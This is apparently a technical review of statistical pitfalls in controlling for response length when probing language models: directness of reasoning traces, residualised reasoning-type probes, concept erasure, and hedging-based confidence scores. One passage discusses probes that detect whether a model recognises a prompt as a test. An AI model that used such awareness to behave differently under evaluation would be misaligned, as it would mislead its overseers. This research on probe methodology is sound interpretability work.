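Since w = N − b, directness can be written as D = −(1 + k)N + kb. At a fixed length, directness rises with difficulty, even though difficulty affects directness only by lengthening the trace. If an easy problem's trace is as long as a hard problem's, it must contain more wandering. A better-fitting curve or narrower bins would not remove this effect, because it comes from comparing traces of equal length.

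In the study, three language models labelled each sentence of the programming traces, for example as a change of strategy or an expression of doubt. With length removed from every variable, strategy changes statistically accounted for 82% of the relationship between difficulty and directness in the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and expressions of doubt for 98%. The researchers calculated each share separately, so the two overlap.

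Each share depends on the product of two relationships, one between difficulty and the behaviour and the other between the behaviour and directness. The product is positive if hard problems involve more changes of strategy and those changes accompany direct paths. It is also positive if, at equal length, hard problems involve fewer changes and those changes accompany indirect paths, as the wandering account holds. Either pattern could therefore produce the same percentages.

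### The shape of the correction

Regressing directness on log length assumes that each doubling of length lowers directness by the same amount. In a random walk, each doubling lowers it by the same proportion instead, so the true curve flattens out and a straight line misses it. Suppose a third of the problems have traces of each of these lengths, and directness is exactly 1/√T:

| Steps | Directness | Fitted from log length | Residual |
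|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.096 | +0.004 |
| 400 | 0.050 | 0.058 | −0.008 |
| 1,600 | 0.025 | 0.021 | +0.004 |

Suppose also that the problems with 1,600-step traces are hard and all the others are equally easy. The rank correlation between difficulty and directness is −0.87 before correction and +0.50 after it, even though directness depends only on length. The residual's rank correlation with length is zero, so checking for a remaining upward or downward trend would not reveal the problem.

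Gjølbye and colleagues tried three alternatives to their main correction. The first regressed directness on 1/√N, which removes the random-walk effect exactly. The second regressed the logarithm of directness on the logarithm of length, which removes any power law, including 1/√N and 1/N. The third compared problems within bins of similar length. They applied the same alternatives to curvature variability, the standard deviation of how sharply the path bends from point to point. The table gives the rank agreement between each alternative's results and those of the main correction.

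| Alternative | Directness | Curvature variability |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on 1/√N | +0.96 | +0.96 |
| Logarithm of the statistic on log N | −0.003 | +0.95 |
| Length bins | −0.62 | +0.50 |

The close agreement with the 1/√N correction is good evidence against the random-walk example. If directness followed 1/√N, that correction would leave only noise, and close agreement would be unlikely.

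The result is less reassuring if directness falls as 1/N, as it would for a path that jumps around in a bounded region. In the three-length example, the log N and 1/√N corrections would then both leave the longest traces with positive residuals, and only the regression of log directness on log length would remove the effect. The first two corrections would agree with each other and disagree with the third, as they do in the table. This doesn't prove that the curve caused the reversal, since taking logarithms also gives more weight to small differences among long traces. But the log-log regression, which suits both simple models of a path, is one of the two corrections that disagree with the headline result.

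Gjølbye and colleagues report that reasoning models still differ from baselines under all four corrections, although the size of the difference varies. They don't specify which models the agreement figures cover. If all six reasoning models ranked above all five baselines under two corrections, the agreement across the eleven models would be at least +0.50, even with the order within each group completely reversed. Values of −0.003 and −0.62 on competitive programming would therefore mean that the groups overlap under at least one of the two corrections, unless the figures cover only the reasoning models or combine several domains.

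*Misstatements, misperceptions, and mistakes in controlling for covariates in observational research* explains that dividing a continuous variable into broad categories leaves differences within each category uncontrolled. Within a broad length bin, harder problems would still tend to have longer and so less direct traces. The disagreement with the binned results may therefore arise because the bins correct too weakly for length, but it doesn't support the main result either.

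Averaging over attempts adds another distortion. Under the 1/√T law, a problem whose attempts all take 1,600 steps has a directness of 0.025. If half the attempts take 400 steps and half take 2,800, mean length is the same but mean directness is 0.034. Problems with more variable lengths look more direct than their mean length predicts. If attempts on hard problems vary more in length, this would contribute to a positive corrected correlation. Regressing directness on length attempt by attempt, before averaging, would avoid the distortion, and the published trajectories make that possible.

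Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) used the logarithmic form from the start in *SPARK*, a related study. They measured how far a model's activations move when a little random noise is added to the input. They then regressed the logarithm of this distance on the logarithm of prompt length, so each residual shows how many times larger or smaller the distance is than expected for that length. This form suits a readout that is always positive and falls by a constant proportion each time the prompt length doubles. The regression corrects only for prompt length, which the model's later reasoning doesn't affect.

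### How far the other checks help

The competitive programming result holds up under several checks. Across the five sampled layers, the corrected correlations for reasoning models range from +0.26 to +0.48. For the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the correlation is +0.51 with 30 attempts per problem and averages +0.44 with random sets of five. Removing attempts that reached the token limit preserves the difference between reasoning models and baselines. These checks cannot show whether length still explains the result, because an error in the length correction could affect every layer and every attempt.

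Gjølbye and colleagues also shuffled the difficulty values among problems and found that the real correlations were far outside the range that shuffling usually produced. This shows that the association is not due to chance, but shuffling also breaks the link between difficulty and length. In the three-length example above, real difficulty would pass the same test. Shuffling difficulty only among problems with traces of similar length would be a stricter test.

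Ranking the residuals from a regression can make them correlate again with the variable that was regressed out, because the regression removes a straight-line relationship between values, not ranks. *A rank-based normalization method with the fully adjusted full-stage procedure* (Chien, 2020) describes this problem in genetics, where researchers often rank residuals before testing them. The most relevant check by Gjølbye and colleagues compares the residuals with log length. For directness, they found little rank correlation between the two. This largely answers the concern about ranks, but the check could miss a U-shaped relationship between the residuals and length.

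Curvature variability still had a moderate negative correlation with length after residualising. Hard problems have longer traces, so this remaining correlation alone would make curvature variability fall with difficulty, the same direction as the reported result (a median of −0.52 for reasoning models in competitive programming). Gjølbye and colleagues recommend the measure as a more stable complement to directness, but its medians under the four corrections are −0.50, −0.46, −0.25 and −0.02, so one correction removes the effect almost entirely.

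For the programming attempts, the corrected correlation is +0.40 among correct traces and +0.10 among incorrect ones, compared with baseline medians of −0.11 and 0.00. The difference between the groups remains, but it is small among incorrect traces.

The researchers also recalculated directness for the first 10% of each trace and found that the programming result is already present there. But 10% of a 16,000-token trace is 1,600 tokens, while 10% of a 1,000-token trace is 100, so relative differences in length remain. Using the first 1,000 tokens of every trace would give all the paths the same number of steps and make the regression unnecessary. The paths would still differ in how close they were to an answer, but a positive correlation with difficulty could no longer come from a badly fitted length curve.

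The comparison with baselines has the same weakness. On programming problems, a baseline's reasoning trace ends where its code begins, typically 38% of the way through the output for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. If baseline traces cover a narrower range of lengths, a straight line fits their relationship with length better, and the correction removes more of the length effect. The difference between the groups could then partly reflect how well the correction works in each.

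### Removing length from the readout but not the label

Gjølbye and colleagues removed length from directness but not from difficulty. The equivalent for a correctness probe is to remove length from the probe's score, but not from the correctness labels, and then compare the scores of right and wrong answers. This underestimates the gap that remains after controlling for length, even when the regression has the right functional form.

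Let Y be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, let L be length, and suppose that

readout = aY + cL + noise.

The gap between right and wrong answers of equal length is a. A regression of the readout on length alone doesn't estimate c, because length also predicts correctness. If a regression of Y on L has slope m, the regression of the readout on L has slope c + am. Subtracting its prediction leaves, apart from a constant,

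a(Y − mL) + noise.

The cL term is gone, but so is part of the effect of correctness. Now compare the average residuals of right and wrong answers. The gap is a minus am times the difference in their average lengths. Since m is Cov(Y, L)/Var(L) and the difference in average lengths is Cov(Y, L)/Var(Y), their product is the squared correlation between correctness and length. The remaining gap is therefore

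a(1 − r_YL²).

Suppose right answers average 2,000 tokens and wrong ones 6,000, with equal numbers of each and a standard deviation of 2,040 tokens within each group. The correlation between correctness and length then has a magnitude of 0.7, and the remaining gap is 51% of a, even if c is zero and length has no effect on the readout. At a magnitude of 0.9, only 19% remains.

The AUROC also falls, but not by the same factor, because the correction adds a little variation within each group. If lengths and noise are normally distributed and the noise has a standard deviation of a/2, the AUROC in this example drops from 0.92 to 0.74. A researcher could easily conclude that the probe had relied mostly on length. The same effect may explain part of the AUROC drop in the owl-prompt test.

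A joint regression, which predicts the readout from correctness and length together, estimates a without this shrinkage. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) gives the theorem that explains why. Removing length from the correctness label and then regressing the readout on what is left gives the joint coefficient for correctness. Removing length from the readout as well doesn't change that coefficient. The one-sided correction removes length from the readout but not from the label, so its gap has to be divided by 1 − r_YL² to recover the joint estimate.

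The same problem occurs in ecology and genetics. Freckleton (2002), in *On the Misuse of Residuals in Ecology*, criticised ecologists for regressing residuals when they should have used multiple regression. Demissie and Cupples (2011), in *Bias due to 2-stage residual-outcome regression analysis in genetic association studies*, examined adjusting a trait for other variables before testing a genetic variant. They found that the estimated genetic effect was 10% too small when the squared correlation between the variant and one of those variables was 0.1, and 50% too small when it was 0.5, while joint regression was unbiased throughout.

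Dixon (2021), in *Biases from Non-Simultaneous Regression with Correlated Covariates*, derived the same factor for supernovae (exploding stars). Astronomers commonly adjust a supernova's brightness for its colour and the speed at which it fades, then compare the adjusted brightness in heavy and light galaxies. Fading speed correlates with galaxy mass, so the first step removes some of the galaxy effect. In simulations based on five sets of real observations, the two-step estimate had to be multiplied by 1.11 to 1.30 in four sets and by 2.07 in the fifth to recover the true effect.

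This shrinkage cannot explain the reversal in the trajectory study. *The regression trap* gives the standardised coefficient from a joint regression in terms of correlations, which for difficulty is

(r_bD − r_bN · r_DN) / (1 − r_bN²).

Removing length from difficulty as well as from path shape leaves the numerator of the one-sided formula unchanged, so both methods give the same sign, but it makes the corrected correlation larger. The programming result can change from −0.73 to +0.41 only if difficulty and length correlate at 0.73 or more. Correcting both sides would therefore raise that result from +0.41 to at least 0.41/√(1 − 0.73²) = +0.60, if the regression has the right functional form.

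Gjølbye and colleagues trained probes to predict difficulty, correcting both the probes' inputs and the difficulty values for length. These probes did not show the advantage for reasoning models that directness showed in competitive programming. But the two analyses correct for length differently, which weakens the evidence that directness captures something the probes miss.

Joint regression increases the standard error of a by a factor of 1/√(1 − r_YL²), which is 1.4 at a correlation of 0.7 and 3.2 at 0.95. It also relies on the assumed curve wherever right and wrong answers have few lengths in common. In the three-length example, a joint regression on log length would still give a positive effect of difficulty, even though there is none.

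## Residualising activations in a probe for reasoning type

The path-shape study regressed length out of a single number per response. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) regressed it out of every number in the activation vector, then trained a probe on the residuals to test whether a language model represents different types of reasoning differently.

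The dataset contained 250 tasks from each of three multiple-choice benchmarks, with each benchmark representing one type of reasoning. LogiQA 2.0, whose questions come with a passage and four options, represented deduction, which draws conclusions that must be true if the premises are. ARC-Challenge, which has four-option science questions, represented induction, which generalises from observed cases. αNLI, whose tasks involve choosing which of two hypotheses better explains two observations, represented abduction, the search for the best explanation.

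The model was Qwen3-14B, which has 40 layers and 5,120 numbers in each activation vector. Sahoo and colleagues saved its activations at the prompt's last token and trained a linear probe at each layer to predict the type of reasoning. At layer 32, the probe was 100% accurate in five-fold cross-validation. They then regressed three covariates out of the layer-32 activations: the task's source benchmark, the number of answer options, and response length. A new probe trained on the residuals was about 33.5% accurate, where chance is 33.3%.

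They concluded that the original probe had detected only the format of the tasks. But the regression would have reduced accuracy to chance even if the model represented reasoning type perfectly.

### The regression in matrix form

Let H be a matrix of activations with one row per task and one column per number in the vector, here 750 by 5,120. Let F be a matrix of covariates with one row per task. Three of its columns record the source, with a 1 in the column for the task's benchmark and a 0 in the other two, and a fourth holds response length. Option count needs no column, because the benchmark already determines it. Ordinary least squares gives a matrix of coefficients B and a matrix of residuals R:

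B = (FᵀF)⁻¹FᵀH

R = H − FB

Each column of H gets its own coefficients, just as if the researcher had run 5,120 separate regressions. Least squares also guarantees that

FᵀR = 0.

For the length and source columns together, the equation means that the residuals have no linear relationship with length. A source column contains a 1 for every task from one benchmark and a 0 for the rest, so for that column the equation means that the benchmark's residuals add up to zero. After the regression, the average activation vector for each of the three benchmarks is therefore zero in every position.

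Sahoo and colleagues used ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients and so removes slightly less of the covariates' effect than ordinary least squares would. They don't give the strength of the penalty. With source as the only covariate and a penalty of 1, a common default, about 1/251 of the original differences between the benchmarks' averages would remain.

### Why accuracy fell to chance

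Source and reasoning type divide these 750 tasks into the same three groups, so giving the three sources the same average also gives the three reasoning types the same average.

*LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) studies linear concept erasure, which means editing activations so that linear classifiers cannot recover a chosen property from them. It proves that if every class has the same average activation vector, no linear predictor can achieve a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. This holds for every convex loss, including the logistic loss commonly used to train probes.

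With a convex loss, replacing each task's prediction with the average prediction for its class never increases the average loss. For a linear probe, this average is the prediction it would make from the class's average activations. If those average activations are equal across classes, every task gets the same prediction, so a constant guess has a loss no higher than the original probe's.

A probe trained on residuals with equal class averages does best with weights of zero, so it predicts the same reasoning type for every task. This is correct for 250 of the 750 tasks, or 33.3%, and the reported 33.5% corresponds to 251. A linear classifier with 5,120 inputs could normally fit any labelling of 750 tasks in its training data, but equal class averages prevent this.

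The guarantee holds only for the data used to fit the regression. Sahoo and colleagues don't say whether they fitted it on all the tasks or only on the training folds. Accuracy should be close to chance if they used only the training folds, but fitting on all the tasks would tend to push it below chance, as in the brain-decoding studies.

The theorem also covers only loss, not ranking. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a linear score can have the same average in two groups and still rank their members better than chance. The corrected presence-or-absence feature in the brain-decoding discussion did this, with an AUROC of 0.89. Minimising logistic loss would not find such a score.

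The probe would fall to chance after residualisation whether or not the model represents reasoning type. Suppose one activation equals exactly 1 for deduction, 2 for induction and 3 for abduction. The regression predicts it perfectly from the source and leaves a residual of zero for every task. Now suppose the model has no representation of reasoning type, and its activations differ between benchmarks only because the vocabulary does. The regression again leaves residuals with the same average for each benchmark, and the probe falls to chance. Because this design cannot separate source from reasoning type, the probe's fall to chance does not show that the model lacks a representation of reasoning type.

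Sahoo and colleagues report that a probe for source also fell from 100% to about 33.5%. This is the same experiment with the classes renamed. They acknowledge that regressing out source may remove genuine signal, and they suggest removing only option count and response length in future work. That would not settle the question either, because a probe that remained accurate could be using differences in subject and vocabulary between the benchmarks.

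### Covariates that only partly overlap with the label

He and colleagues worked out what happens when an attribute and a label, each with two values, partly overlap. Let β be the difference in the share of positive cases between the attribute's two groups. If 75% of one group and 25% of the other are positive, β is 0.5. Erasing the attribute equalises the groups' average scores, so it also removes the difference that β would produce.

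The loss falls on pairs that follow the association, in which the positive case comes from the group with more positives and the negative case from the other group. If scores follow bell curves of equal spread, and erasure doesn't otherwise change how well they separate the label, the AUROC for these pairs is

Φ((1 − β)z).

Here Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution below x, and Φ(z) is the AUROC within each group. If that AUROC is 0.95, the value for pairs that follow the association is 0.79 at β = 0.5, 0.57 at β = 0.9, and 0.5 at β = 1. At β = 1, all pairs follow the association, and the one-sided shrinkage factor from the path-shape section, 1 − r², reaches zero.

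With less overlap, a control can leave much of the signal in place, which makes the result informative. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from a language model's representations of short biographies, then used the representations to predict each person's profession. Accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. Overlap was also limited in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, where prompt length only modestly predicted whether the code would pass. The residualised probe's success is informative because it could have failed.

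He and colleagues also propose a way to avoid removing the label's signal along with the attribute's. Their method estimates how activations vary with the attribute within each class and removes only that variation. They tested it on chest X-rays, with a collapsed lung as the label and a chest tube as the attribute. About 88% of images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without one. Ordinary erasure made linear classifiers worse at detecting collapsed lungs, and the new method recovered most of the lost performance.

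For a correctness probe, the equivalent would be to estimate the relationship between activations and length separately for right and wrong answers. This would preserve the part of the average difference between the two classes that the relationship with length within each class doesn't explain. But length would still be partly predictable from the adjusted activations, because it correlates with correctness. The method wouldn't work for the reasoning-type study because all the deduction tasks come from LogiQA, so the effect of source can't be estimated within that class.

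### Option count, written reasoning and steering

The other tests by Sahoo and colleagues don't depend on the regression. In one, they kept only the 500 four-option tasks, and a probe still separated LogiQA from ARC almost perfectly. Option count therefore can't be the whole explanation for the original result, but the probe may have used either reasoning type or another difference, such as the passages in LogiQA.

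The researchers also trained a classifier on option count alone and reported an accuracy of 33.3%, which appears to be a mistake. Every two-option task is from αNLI, so a classifier can get all 250 of those right. For the 500 four-option tasks, it can predict either of the other two types and get 250 more right, for a total of 500 out of 750, or 66.7%. The reported 33.3% is chance accuracy, so it does not support their claim that option count is easy to exploit. The discrepancy doesn't affect the residual result, because source already determines option count.

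Sahoo and colleagues also compared the model's written reasoning with short descriptions of deduction, induction and abduction. They used the model's last layer to turn each text into a vector, then assigned each response to the description with the most similar vector. The assigned type matched the benchmark's type for 42.5% of responses, against 33.3% expected by chance. They took this as evidence that the model uses much the same strategy for all three types.

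The match is small but clearly better than chance, since the standard error is under two percentage points. Its size is hard to interpret because the researchers don't report testing the method on reasoning of a known type. For example, their description of deduction mentions syllogisms and "modus ponens", but a model can reason deductively without using either term. The match could also exceed chance because the benchmarks differ in subject matter.

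The remaining test used steering, which means adding a vector to the activations while the model generates text. The vector pointed from the average activations for one reasoning type to the average for another. Sahoo and colleagues applied it to at most 15 tasks that the model had previously got wrong, and the model then got 40.0% of them right. Random directions of the same strength gave 31.7% on average. Five of the 20 random directions did at least as well as the steering vector, so

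p = (5 + 1)/(20 + 1) = 0.286.

With 15 tasks, 40.0% is six correct answers and 31.7% is fewer than five. The p-value could have fallen below 0.05 only if none of the random directions had matched the steering vector. An experiment this small could easily miss a real effect. A significant result would have been ambiguous too, because the steering vector captures every average difference between two benchmarks, including format and topic.

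In another steering experiment, the researchers added vectors for two reasoning types at once. The output became incoherent every time, both with these vectors and with pairs of random vectors, so the comparison cannot show whether the direction matters.

### Response length comes after the activations

Sahoo and colleagues read the activations before the model had written anything, so response length could not have affected them. The activations can affect length, however, and they contain the rough forecast of length that Merzouk and colleagues measured. The activations may also contain plans for other aspects of the response. Merzouk and colleagues cite research that traced a model choosing a rhyme word before writing the line that ends with it.

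If a model recognises that a problem calls for deduction and plans a long series of steps, response length is a consequence of the property the probe is meant to detect. Regressing response length out of the prompt's activations then removes part of the representation of the plan. This effect hardly matters in this study, because removing source already equalises the averages, but it could matter in any study that removes response length from activations at the end of a prompt. Prompt length doesn't have this problem, because the prompt is complete before the model computes those activations.

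### Varying format and label separately

A better design makes the covariate vary within each class. Devbunova (2026) used this design in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* to study probes that predict whether a prompt is a test or an ordinary request. Researchers usually train such probes on benchmark questions and user requests, which differ in format as well as purpose.

Devbunova compared four groups of prompts for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The two usual groups were questions from standard benchmarks and requests from ShareGPT, a collection of user conversations. For the third, another language model rewrote some of the ShareGPT requests in benchmark format. The fourth was conversational prompts from a dialogue benchmark.

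The median benchmark question was originally 248 characters long, and the median user request was 113. Devbunova therefore sampled requests to match the questions' distribution of lengths, leaving 1,076 prompts in each of these two groups. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe classified as tests from activations in layer 24.

| Prompts | Probe trained on the usual two groups | Probe trained on all four groups |
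|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Conversational test prompts | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Requests in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe had relied on format. Rewriting requests in an academic tone without changing their structure barely affected it, so formal language alone doesn't explain the errors.

The results are weaker evidence that the probe trained on all four groups detected testing. Both groups of requests came from ShareGPT, while all the test prompts came from other datasets, so source still coincided with the label. Devbunova also matched lengths only between the usual two groups. The conversational test prompts were shorter, and the rewritten requests slightly longer. Devbunova claims only that the usual training data can't isolate a representation of being tested, not that models lack one.

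Sahoo and colleagues suggest probing for different kinds of reasoning within a single benchmark, such as LogiQA. The examples would then all come from the same source, and a researcher could regress out response length without automatically removing the differences between the kinds of reasoning. The researcher would still need to be careful if response length differed between them.

### Fixed and refitted probes

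After residualising activations, a researcher can apply a probe trained earlier or train a new one. If the earlier probe is linear and its weights stay fixed, residualising the activations is the same as residualising its score. With w for the weights, the scores are Hw, apart from a constant, and the corrected scores are

Rw = Hw − F(FᵀF)⁻¹Fᵀ(Hw).

The right-hand side is the residual from regressing the scores on the covariates. Suppose two activations rise by 0.3 and 0.1 per thousand tokens, and their probe weights are 2 and −1. The probe's score then rises by 2 × 0.3 − 1 × 0.1 = 0.5 per thousand tokens. Subtracting 0.5 from the score for each thousand tokens gives the same result as correcting both activations before applying the probe.

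A single regression on the score can therefore replace thousands of regressions on activations. The equivalence holds for the probe's raw sum but not for a probability calculated from it, because that conversion is nonlinear.

Refitting can change a probe's weights, so the refitted probe may use information about the label that the original did not, or traces of length that the regression left. In the three-length example from the path-shape section, the regression left a negative residual at the middle length and equal positive residuals at the other two. A probe could use an activation with residuals like these to identify the middle-length responses perfectly.

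For a continuous variable such as length, the guarantee in *LEACE* covers only linear regression with squared error. A new linear probe may still be able to tell from these residuals whether a response falls within a particular range of lengths. If middle-length responses are most likely to be right, the probe can use this to predict correctness. In the experiment by Su and colleagues, accuracy peaked at a length below the maximum, so the relationship between length and accuracy need not be linear.

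The biographies experiment illustrates the difference between fixed and refitted classifiers. Belrose and colleagues measured the gap between women and men in how often the classifier identified their profession correctly. With the original classifier, erasure reduced this gap from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the classifier to the erased representations restored much of the gap, raising it to 0.158, but increased accuracy only from 77.3% to 78.1%.

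The code study also refitted its probe, but its results help show how much nonlinear traces of prompt length could contribute. Using prompt length alone, a random forest, gradient boosting and a small neural network reached AUROCs of 0.642 to 0.657, no higher than logistic regression's 0.657. Even a refitted probe that recovered prompt length exactly would be unlikely to reach the residualised probe's 0.842 from length alone, although it could combine length with other information.

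Whether to keep the original probe or refit it on the length-corrected activations depends on the claim. Keeping the original probe shows how much of its score remains after the correction. Refitting shows whether a linear probe can still predict the label from the corrected activations, but a good result needs a check for nonlinear length effects.

### Correcting activations when length is unknown

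Regressing length out of an activation vector requires the length of the corresponding response. A monitor that reads activations at the end of the prompt does not have this length. Belrose and colleagues derived an alternative that requires lengths only when fitting the correction.

Let h be a response's activation vector, L its length and L̄ the average length. Let c be the vector of covariances between each activation and length. With length as the only covariate, residualising gives

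h − c(L − L̄)/Var(L).

The alternative replaces actual length with L̂, the best linear prediction of length from the activations themselves:

h − c(L̂ − L̄)/Var(L̂).

This is a projection, so applying it again would change nothing. Both formulas remove all covariance with length on the data used to fit them, but the projection changes the activations more. If the activations explain half the variance in length, the projection's average squared change is twice as large. Belrose and colleagues show that subtracting the regression's prediction is the smallest change that removes this covariance when length is known, and that their projection is the smallest linear change that does so using only the activations.

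Projecting a length probe's weight direction out of the activations differs from residualising them, and may not remove all the length information. Suppose one activation is a random number x and another is x + z, where z is −1 for short responses and +1 for long ones. The best length probe subtracts the first activation from the second. Projecting out this direction orthogonally leaves their sum, 2x + z, unchanged, and that sum still depends on length. The LEACE projection instead replaces the second activation with x, which leaves no length information.

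The projection uses only the activations, so it can't add information about length that they didn't already contain. Subtracting a prediction based on actual length can add such information, which is how length leaks into nonlinear classifiers.

The projection also needs enough data to estimate the relationship between activations and length. With 5,120 activations and 750 tasks, linear regression can usually reproduce every length in the fitting data exactly. L̂ then equals L, so the two corrections give identical results on those tasks. On new tasks, L̂ will be less accurate, and some linear information about length may remain. He et al. found that, for a strong signal, the squared error left by erasure grows with the number of dimensions divided by the number of cases. They also note that a probe refitted to the erased fitting data has an AUROC of 0.5 by construction, so checking for remaining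 length information requires new responses.

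## Hedging words and confidence scores after length is removed

Researchers can also estimate whether an answer is right without activations, by counting hedging words in the text or by using the probabilities the model assigned to its tokens. Length affects these measures too, and the same corrections apply. Althoubi compared twelve confidence measures on 74,944 responses and found that one of them, a count of hedging words, lost its predictive value after a correction for length.

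The responses came from six open-weight models. Two of them ran both with and without their reasoning mode, making eight configurations. Each configuration answered 1,171 problems eight times each. The problems came from three open-ended competition mathematics sets (MATH-500, AIME and AMC) and two multiple-choice benchmarks (GPQA-Diamond, with four options, and MMLU-Pro, with ten).

For Qwen3-8B with reasoning on, residualising the hedge count on response length lowered the count's AUROC on MATH-500 from 0.807 to 0.474. Althoubi also compared the raw count with the count divided by length, and in that comparison the AUROC fell from 0.815 to 0.611.

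Althoubi doesn't explain why the two raw figures differ, or say which model and dataset the second comparison used. That comparison may have used another model or a different selection from the eight responses per problem. Qwen3-8B gave only about 170 wrong answers on MATH-500, so a difference of 0.008 is within sampling error. Still, 0.474 and 0.611 may not come from the same responses.

### Dividing by length and subtracting a prediction

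For a response with H hedges in L tokens, the two corrections are

density = H / L

residual = H − a − bL,

where a and b come from a regression of H on L. Dividing fails when hedges don't build up at a steady rate. Suppose a model writes no hedges in its first 1,000 tokens, while it sets up the problem, and one per 100 tokens after that. A 2,000-token response then contains 10 hedges and a 6,000-token response contains 50. The densities are 0.50 and 0.83 per hundred tokens, so density still separates long responses from short ones. The residuals are both zero.

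Confidence scores based on token probabilities vary with response length in practice. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025) measured this in translation, summarisation and school arithmetic. The probability of a whole response is a product of numbers below 1, so longer responses look more uncertain. Perplexity averages over tokens to correct for this, but in Llama-3.1-8B's translations from German the averaging reversed the trend, and perplexity fell as length increased.

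The density AUROC of 0.611 is above chance, although Althoubi writes that dividing by length "destroys" the signal. Wrong answers may contain more hedges than right answers of the same length, or hedging may become denser in all long responses. The correlation between density and length would help distinguish these explanations.

### How the hedging score falls to 0.474

Althoubi replaced the counts and lengths with their ranks before the regression, which suits any relationship that rises steadily, even along a curve. Ranks also make the result easy to predict. If there are no ties, the difference in average rank between wrong and right answers is proportional to the AUROC minus 0.5, and the slope of the regression is the Spearman correlation ρ between hedging and length. Length alone has an AUROC of 0.868 on these responses, so the gap left after the correction is proportional to

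(0.807 − 0.5) − ρ(0.868 − 0.5) = 0.307 − 0.368ρ.

This is zero when ρ is 0.83. If the residuals are normally distributed, a ρ of 0.87 gives an AUROC of 0.474. Althoubi doesn't report ρ, but such a value is plausible. Devic, Peale and colleagues counted similar words in responses from two reasoning models and found median correlations with length well above 0.8 (*Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, 2025).

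The same calculation can also remove hedging from length. With ρ at 0.87, length would still have an AUROC of about 0.69. On these responses, then, length contains nearly all the predictive information in the hedge count, plus some that the hedge count lacks.

Gemma-3-12B's hedging score ended even lower, falling from 0.467 to 0.148. The leakage described in the brain-decoding section is a likelier cause than a real tendency for responses with more hedges to be right much more often than others of equal length. If Gemma rarely hedges, most of its responses tie at zero, and subtracting a length-based prediction ranks the tied responses by length. The longest ones then seem to hedge least for their length and so look most likely to be right. Length alone has an AUROC of 0.893 for this model on MATH-500, so ranking responses by length in the wrong direction would give 0.107, not far from 0.148.

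The correction also raised a last-token probe's score from 0.466 to 0.510. Althoubi concludes that length had been suppressing the probe's signal, but 0.510 is barely above chance.

### Regression corrections for confidence scores

Vashurin and colleagues residualise confidence scores without using ranks. They fit a straight line to one set of responses and use it to correct the scores of new ones, which requires no correctness labels. They used this version for translation, where quality hardly depends on length. In arithmetic and summarisation, quality does depend on length, so they fitted another line to predict quality from length and put that trend back:

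corrected u = u − (αL + β) − (δL + γ).

Here u is the uncertainty score, αL + β is the score predicted for a response of length L, and δL + γ is the expected quality of that response. Longer arithmetic responses are correct less often, so this version raises their uncertainty scores again.

To evaluate the scores, Vashurin and colleagues discarded the most uncertain responses first and measured how much the average quality of the rest improved, on a scale where random order gets 0 and perfect order gets 1. On GSM8K, removing the effect of length raised the best result from 0.36 to 0.40 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.39 to 0.40 for Gemma 2 9B. The gain averaged 0.09 for perplexity but zero for whole-response probability, probably because long responses already scored as uncertain on that measure.

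The correction deliberately adds a length-based prediction of quality, so these gains are not evidence that the scores contain information beyond length. Adding that prediction makes sense for catching wrong answers, but a researcher who wants to know what a readout measures should leave it out.

Vashurin and colleagues found no consistent benefit from quadratic or cubic curves, but they warn that a straight line may not be enough for multi-step reasoning, "where uncertainty may follow phase-specific patterns". Althoubi cites this warning in support of using ranks. Ranks can handle a curve that always rises or always falls. But if a model hedges heavily while exploring approaches and hardly at all while checking its result, the expected number of hedges depends on how long each phase lasts as well as on total length, and ranks don't correct for that.

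### Whether reasoning training makes length informative

Devic and colleagues argue that length becomes a useful sign of confidence only after reasoning training. They tested six reasoning models derived from Qwen2.5 on ten datasets. Althoubi summarises their AUROCs for length as 0.56 to 0.60 without reasoning training and 0.62 to 0.79 with it.

Devic and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to see whether GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning for reasoning models, was responsible. GRPO divides each response's reward signal by its length, so a long wrong answer receives a smaller penalty per token than a short one. This could teach a model to be wordy when it is wrong. They compared GRPO with a variant that omits the division. Averaged over the ten datasets, length's AUROC rose from 0.558 to 0.585 with GRPO and to 0.591 with the variant. The division therefore can't be the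 main cause, though both increases are small.

Althoubi found no such effect of reasoning on MATH-500. Length had an average AUROC of 0.872 in the four reasoning configurations and 0.878 in the other four. Switching reasoning off lowered it only from 0.868 to 0.838 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.865 to 0.854 for Qwen3-32B. The switch doesn't undo a model's training, so Gemma-3-27B, which Althoubi says had no reasoning training, is more relevant evidence. Length had its highest AUROC, 0.929, for that model.

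Length can therefore be highly informative without reasoning training, at least in mathematics. This is compatible with Devic and colleagues' finding that reasoning training made length somewhat more informative on mostly non-mathematical questions. Neither study measured length's AUROC on open-ended mathematics before and after reasoning training.

Althoubi attributes the disagreement to answer format. Length had an AUROC of up to 0.965 on open-ended mathematics but no more than 0.798 on multiple choice. Althoubi says response length barely varies in the datasets that Devic and colleagues used, but those include free-response datasets such as TriviaQA, where length reached 0.810 for the reasoning model OpenThinker2-32B. That is higher than any of Althoubi's multiple-choice results. Althoubi's open-ended problems are also all mathematical, so the comparison can't separate the effect of format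 from that of subject.

Multiple choice also lowers the AUROC of every confidence measure, because lucky and unlucky guesses look the same. Althoubi estimates that 53% of Gemma-3-12B's right answers on GPQA-Diamond were lucky guesses, which would limit any measure based on the model's own output to an AUROC of 0.735. Part of the difference between formats is therefore due to guessing rather than length.

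### When the correctness label depends on length

All of these AUROCs depend on the labels being right. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) examines how the grader's mistakes affect AUROC. If the mistakes are unrelated to the confidence score, they push its AUROC towards 0.5 but don't favour one score over another. If both the mistakes and the score depend on length, the AUROC is biased.

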